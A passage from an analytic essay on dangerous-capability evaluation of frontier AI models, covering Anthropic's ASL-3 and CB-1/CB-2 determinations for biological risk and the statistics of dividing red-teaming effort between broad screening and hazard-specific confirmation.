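Developers have to act before anyone has settled these questions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, according to the company's *Activating ASL3 Protections*. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. The ASL-3 protections include filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related information and more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's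 chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky but that "we can't rule it out".

The evidence came from most of the substitutes described above. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers the planning trial, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and knowledge questions, among others. Zhang and colleagues write that the planning trial showed notable uplift and contributed to the decision. Anthropic later explained that because results were improving, it could no longer confidently rule out help to people with basic scientific training. Under the company's rules, failing to rule out the capability was enough for the decision, so it didn't have to identify the capability first.

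Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4. Its evidence included the creative biology questions, the specialist's report and six computational tasks on analysing and designing pathogens. On four of those tasks, every model scored clearly below the threshold for concern. On some tasks, models did well by finding or remembering published results, so their scores overstated their ability to do original work. When the aim is to rule out a capability, overstating it is safer than understating it.

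Hong and colleagues' trial, which included Opus 4, began about a month after the decision. The small uplift they measured doesn't show that the precaution was unnecessary. They didn't test planning or acquisition, where Anthropic had seen the model help, and their interval includes a doubling even in the laboratory. The precaution also had fairly minor drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters might sometimes block legitimate questions, but it could remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

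### CB-1 and CB-2

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new policy that puts less emphasis on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the company's evaluations. The policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to produce and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers new weapons and help that a team would otherwise need from rare experts.

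Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, one reason was that the model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. This doesn't by itself show that the model helps people with only a basic background. An expert can recognise good advice and has the manual skill to use it, and the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that a novice would gain as much.

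In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, which it described as "functionally replacing rare expert talent". The margin below CB-2 seems to have been shrinking. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about the earlier Mythos 5, but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", as quoted in *Claude Fable 5*. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

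In July, Anthropic had also placed Claude Opus 5 between the two levels because it judged the model's chemical and biological risk to be no greater than that of Mythos 5. Comparing a new model with one already studied saves work, but the conclusion about Opus 5 can't be more certain than the unclear judgement about Mythos 5. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin to allow for this kind of uncertainty, and note that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk.

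Outside reviewers have criticised both the evidence and the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the argument that the model has not reached CB-2 depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May 2026. Human trials measure uplift better than automated tests, and Anthropic had been running more of them, including one in creative biology for Claude Opus 4.6. But outsiders can't easily repeat a trial that needs scarce specialists and a model without safeguards, so they mostly have to trust Anthropic's account.

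*Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* objects that Anthropic made a threshold harder to reach by rewording it to refer to expertise that only a few world-leading specialists have. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The paper points out that a model that falls short of the new threshold may still have reached the old one, and the published result doesn't show whether it did. The new threshold is also harder to test, because evaluators can't recruit a comparison group of 76 world-leading specialists, as they can with novices, if only a handful exist.

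## Dividing effort between breadth and confirmation

The laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks and covered part of one hazard. Few evaluators could test every hazard that way, so they have to decide how many to test and how thoroughly. Psychologists face the same choice when they decide whether to spend an hour of testing on measuring many traits roughly or one trait well.

### Range against accuracy in psychological tests

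The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described this trade-off in a 1957 book on using tests to make personnel decisions. They called a test's range its bandwidth and its accuracy its fidelity, borrowing both terms from communications engineering.

Shavelson (2009) recounts in *Lee J. Cronbach* that Cronbach came across Claude Shannon's information theory while working at a Navy laboratory. Cronbach hoped it would help explain how reliable and valid tests are. It didn't, but it led him to the statistician Abraham Wald's work on decisions, and he began to think of interpreting a test as following a decision rule. On this view, a rough test can be worth giving if the decision is easy to reverse, such as whom to invite for an interview.

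*Validation of the German Version of the Social Functioning Scale* has a concrete example, from a questionnaire for people with schizophrenia. The part about social withdrawal has only five questions, and its reliability is 0.59, compared with 0.81 for the whole questionnaire. (The measure is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when a test has more questions and when people answer them more consistently.) The study suggests that the withdrawal questions are too few and too varied. A standard formula predicts that multiplying the number of similar questions by k changes a reliability of r to

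kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

To reach 0.81, the withdrawal part would need 15 questions, about three times as many as it has now. If the questionnaire can't get any longer, the ten extra questions have to replace questions on other topics.

Psychologists disagree about whether employers should use broad or narrow personality tests. Ones and Viswesvaran (1996), in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, defended broad measures for predicting overall job performance. *Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection* replied that several narrow measures, used together, always predict better than one broad measure that combines them. The reply is persuasive if the employer has time for several narrow tests, but often there isn't time.

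A broad test suits a broad question about an AI model, such as whether it needs closer study, while finding out whether the model can help a novice grow a virus calls for a narrow test. The parallel with personality tests is limited. An employer can reasonably average a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, but averaging would make a model that is harmless in nine areas and catastrophic in the tenth look fairly safe.

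### Ten hazards and 2,995 prompts

Suppose a model gives seriously harmful help once in every 1,000 prompts about some hazard. To keep the chance of missing this below 5 per cent, a team needs about 2,995 independent prompts, according to Kaur's calculation for clean results. If the team spreads those prompts over ten hazards, each gets about 300, and the chance of missing help that rare on any given hazard is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent.

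Whether the team should spread its prompts across hazards depends on what it wants to know. If all ten hazards are present, the chance of missing every one is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the team is as likely to find something as it would be with all its prompts on one hazard. But it would find only two or three of the ten on average, so it would have a poor idea of which dangerous capabilities the model has.

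If only one of the ten hazards is present and nobody knows which, spreading the prompts across all ten finds it 26 per cent of the time. Putting them all on one hazard chosen at random finds it less than 10 per cent of the time, because the choice is usually wrong. A team with no information about which hazard is present therefore does better to spread its prompts. Neither plan comes close to excluding all ten hazards at the 5 per cent level, which would take about 30,000 prompts.

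Usually the team does know something. Let w be how much finding a hazard matters, meaning the probability that it is present multiplied by how bad it would be to miss it. If p is the harm rate, the next prompt after n clean ones is worth

w × p × (1 − p)ⁿ,

because it only helps if it is the first to elicit the harm. The team should put each prompt wherever this value is highest. After 2,995 clean prompts on one hazard, (1 − p)ⁿ has fallen to 0.05, so the next prompt there is worth a twentieth of what the first one was.

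It follows that if one hazard matters at least 20 times as much as each of the others, the whole budget should go to it. If it matters five times as much, it should get about 1,750 prompts and the other nine about 139 each. The chance of missing it is then 17 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for each of the others. A factor of 20 isn't extreme, since the harms that red-teamers look for range from an insulting poem to a pandemic. (The calculation assumes that the harm rate is the same for every hazard, which nobody would know in advance.)

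A team can also use fewer prompts by looking for something more common, such as borderline answers. Kaur points out that the harm rate depends on the judge, and is higher when a stricter judge also flags borderline answers. If the model gives borderline answers to one prompt in 100, 299 prompts give a team a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The 300 prompts per hazard are then enough to look for warning signs of all ten. But many models that give borderline answers couldn't do the dangerous task, so somebody has to check the warnings.

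### A broad screen followed by a specific test

The obvious arrangement is to screen for many hazards with little effort on each, then follow up each warning with a hazard-specific evaluation. This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how such a design behaves.

Ten hazards each have a 10 per cent chance of being present in a new model. The broad screen flags 60 per cent of the hazards that are present and, wrongly, 20 per cent of those that aren't. After a flag, the probability that the hazard is present is

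(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25 per cent.

A flag is therefore wrong three times out of four. The team then runs a hazard-specific test, which detects 90 per cent of the capabilities that are present and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of those that are absent. A positive result raises the probability to

(0.25 × 0.90) / (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 86 per cent.

The table compares this design with two others. It covers 100 models with ten possible hazards each, or 1,000 combinations of model and hazard. The hazard is present in 100 combinations and absent in 900.

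| | Screen, then test what it flags | Test everything directly | Test two severe hazards directly, screen for the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific tests needed | 240 | 1,000 | 392 |
| Hazards found, out of 100 present | 54 | 90 | 61 |
| False findings, out of 900 absent | 9 | 45 | 16 |
| Share of findings that are correct | 86% | 67% | 79% |

Screening first cuts the number of specific tests by three quarters and makes the findings more trustworthy, because a false finding has to get past both stages. But as the second row shows, 40 of the 100 hazards that are present never reach the specific test, and that test misses another six. A better specific test could recover only those six.

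Missing 40 per cent may be tolerable for moderate harms, especially if the developer can fix the problem after release, but not for a pathogen. Severe hazards that someone can already name should therefore get a specific test, whatever the screen shows. In the right-hand column, the team does this for two hazards and finds 18 of the 20 cases where one of them is present. It would have found about 11 if it had relied on the screen.

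Under this design, a hazard that the screen never flagged still has a 5.3 per cent chance of being present, compared with 3.4 per cent for one that the screen flagged and the specific test then cleared. The unflagged hazard is more likely to be present because it never received the specific test. A reader of the final report might nevertheless worry more about the flagged hazard because it once raised an alarm.

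The team must also reserve money for follow-up tests. The screen will flag 2.4 hazards per model on average, and if the flags are independent, four specific tests will be enough for about 93 per cent of models. A team that spends everything on the screen will typically end up with two or three warnings, most of them false, and won't be able to tell which ones are false.

### Why confirmation needs a new test

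The 86 per cent figure is correct only if the specific test and the screen make different mistakes. Suppose both use the same AI judge, which tends to accept laboratory procedures that are fluent but wrong. If it wrongly accepts a procedure in the screen, it will often do so again in the specific test. If the specific test confirms half of the screen's false alarms instead of the expected 5 per cent, the chance that the capability is present after a positive result falls to 38 per cent.

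Reusing the screen's own results is worse, because the team has already picked out the ones that look most alarming. Suppose a model succeeds at 2 per cent of attempts in each of ten areas, and a team makes 100 attempts in each. There is a 78 per cent chance that at least one area will show four or more successes by luck, which is at least twice the true rate. If the team follows up the most alarming area, it should expect about two successes in the next 100 attempts. If it adds the new attempts to the old ones, the luck in the first set will still inflate the combined success rate.

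The confirming test should therefore use new tasks, and preferably new testers and a different judge. It can keep the elicitation method that worked in the screen. If a red-teamer found that the model writes much better exploits when it can run a debugger (a tool for finding faults in a program), the model should have the debugger in the confirming test too. The new tasks test whether the screen's hypothesis about what the model can do holds beyond the cases that suggested it.

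The team also needs to choose its criterion for success before seeing the results. In an intrusion test, for example, success could mean getting into one machine, stealing a file or staying undetected for an hour, and each may sound reasonable afterwards. Suppose the evaluators have five such criteria, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If they report success whenever any of the five is met, the chance of a false alarm is 23 per cent. Even if they never miss a real capability, a positive result after a flag then means only about a 60 per cent chance that the capability is present.

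Choosing the definition of success after seeing the scores can bias the result in either direction. A developer that wants to release a model can choose the strictest definition, and a tester who sells safety audits can choose the loosest. Kaur recommends that evaluators publish their harm categories, target detection rates, sampling plan and decision criteria before testing. Current reporting falls far short of this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

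A team with a fixed criterion should still follow up surprises. If the confirming test for network attacks shows that the model is unexpectedly good at deceiving staff over the phone, the team should investigate this as a new flag, which needs its own confirming test.

### Staged testing in practice

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes two stages of testing. The company first runs automated tests that it can repeat often, then uses deeper studies, such as expert red-teaming, to check what those tests indicate. Unlike the screen in the example, the automated tests already concern named hazards. Red-teaming comes afterward, when experts examine one of those hazards closely, so neither stage covers a hazard that OpenAI hasn't named.

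*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies with risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks, and their frameworks mostly kept to predefined categories such as biological weapons and cyber attacks. The median score for risk identification as a whole was 16 per cent. A company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each point would have scored 47 per cent.

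The scores reflect written commitments, which can differ from practice. OpenAI, for example, does run open-ended exercises with outside testers. But a company can drop a practice more quietly if it never committed to it in writing, and open-ended testing is probably one of the easiest things to cut when a release is late, because nobody can say what it would have found.

Stelling and colleagues also found problems with how companies fix criteria in advance. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and they often set thresholds using words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. An evaluator can hardly confirm that a model has crossed such a threshold. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

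Another proposal is to run benchmarks first and have expert red teams examine only the models that score high. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary expert study. But a dangerous model that scores low would never reach the experts. For example, a benchmark-first rule could have cleared GPT-4 Turbo before tests with better software showed how well it could exploit buffer overflows. The safety of this approach therefore depends on how well the benchmark elicits a model's capabilities.

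Jin and colleagues compared their automated judge with three experts on chemical and biological questions. On a 100-point scale, the judge's scores were 23.8 points higher than the experts' for how well models resisted pressure, and 18.4 points higher for how harmful their answers were. But it put the results in a broadly similar order, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A judge like that is good enough for a first stage that helps decide which models experts should examine, but not for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Jin and colleagues use it only for ranking.

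The European Union's approach is closest to the right-hand column of the table. Stelling and colleagues explain that makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. Under the code's final text, from July 2025, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attack; and harmful manipulation. Their evaluations must also include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of what the model can do. This combination is sensible because the four risks get attention even if nothing raises an alarm, and the open-ended testing has a chance of finding something the tests for those risks would miss. How well it works will depend on the effort behind it, since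 open-ended testing can mean as little as a few people chatting with a model for an afternoon.

Several organisations can divide the work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that one audit may concentrate on a particular domain, as long as the auditing system as a whole covers a company's software, hardware and management. Ten auditors, each testing for a different hazard with 2,995 prompts, could each keep the chance of missing that hazard below 5 per cent. Together they would use ten times as many prompts as one auditor, and someone would still have to check whether any other hazard had no auditor.

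### When to buy more breadth, and when more depth

People who want more breadth tend to think that the lists of hazards are wrong or incomplete. Raman and colleagues warn that concentrating on the misuse of advanced capabilities can draw attention away from the harms of models already in use, including discrimination and misinformation. Their November 2024 draft covered only risks defined by a model's capabilities, but for this reason they added wider harms to society after a workshop. They recommend extensive open-ended red-teaming for risks that the existing literature doesn't cover.

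They also want evaluators to look at how capabilities interact. A model that is mediocre at both hacking and working alone might still be dangerous because it can keep trying all night without supervision. Separate tests of each capability could miss that, but a tester with no fixed subject might find it by chance.

The case for breadth depends on testers recognising an unfamiliar danger when they see one, and on someone following up what they find. It is plausible that testers would recognise the danger in an imitated voice, but much less plausible that they would recognise it in a correct step of a laboratory procedure.

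The argument for depth is that a model's result on one test is a poor guide to its result on another. Even within chemical and biological misuse, Jin and colleagues found only weak to moderate correlations, from 0.33 to 0.56, between scores for their three stages of misuse, though these figures are rough because they come from only 12 models. Testing three stages for each of ten hazards would take 30 measurements, and a broad red team is unlikely to do any of them well.

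Testing a list of hazards in depth is useful only if the list includes the hazards that matter and each test is based on the right threat model. An excellent test of whether a model can help make a known pathogen won't detect a danger that isn't on the list. These assumptions seem fairly safe for the worst hazards, because governments worried about biological weapons and attacks on power grids long before chatbots existed. They are less safe for harms that arise from what is new about AI models, such as many agents working together.

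How deeply a team can test each hazard also depends on how much work it takes to add another. Jin and colleagues designed their framework so that a new domain can be added as a module while the rest of the procedure stays the same. If this works across many domains, the trade-off between breadth and depth becomes less severe. So far they have only one complete module, for chemistry and biology, and a pilot for cybersecurity. Specialists would still have to write the questions and marking rules for each new module, which is a large part of the work.

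A reasonable plan is to test directly for a short list of severe hazards, put most of the remaining effort into open search, and reserve some for following up on what the search finds. Having that reserve matters more than the exact split. Early in training, a developer might put more effort into breadth, because a problem missed then can still turn up later, and shift towards in-depth testing as the release approaches.

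Broad testing is still needed after a specific test is complete. Because companies keep changing their models, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions their findings depend on, and that the findings expire when those assumptions no longer hold. They also want continuous automated monitoring between the deeper reviews. A quick, broad check can't repeat a laboratory trial, but it may show that the model has changed enough to need a new one.
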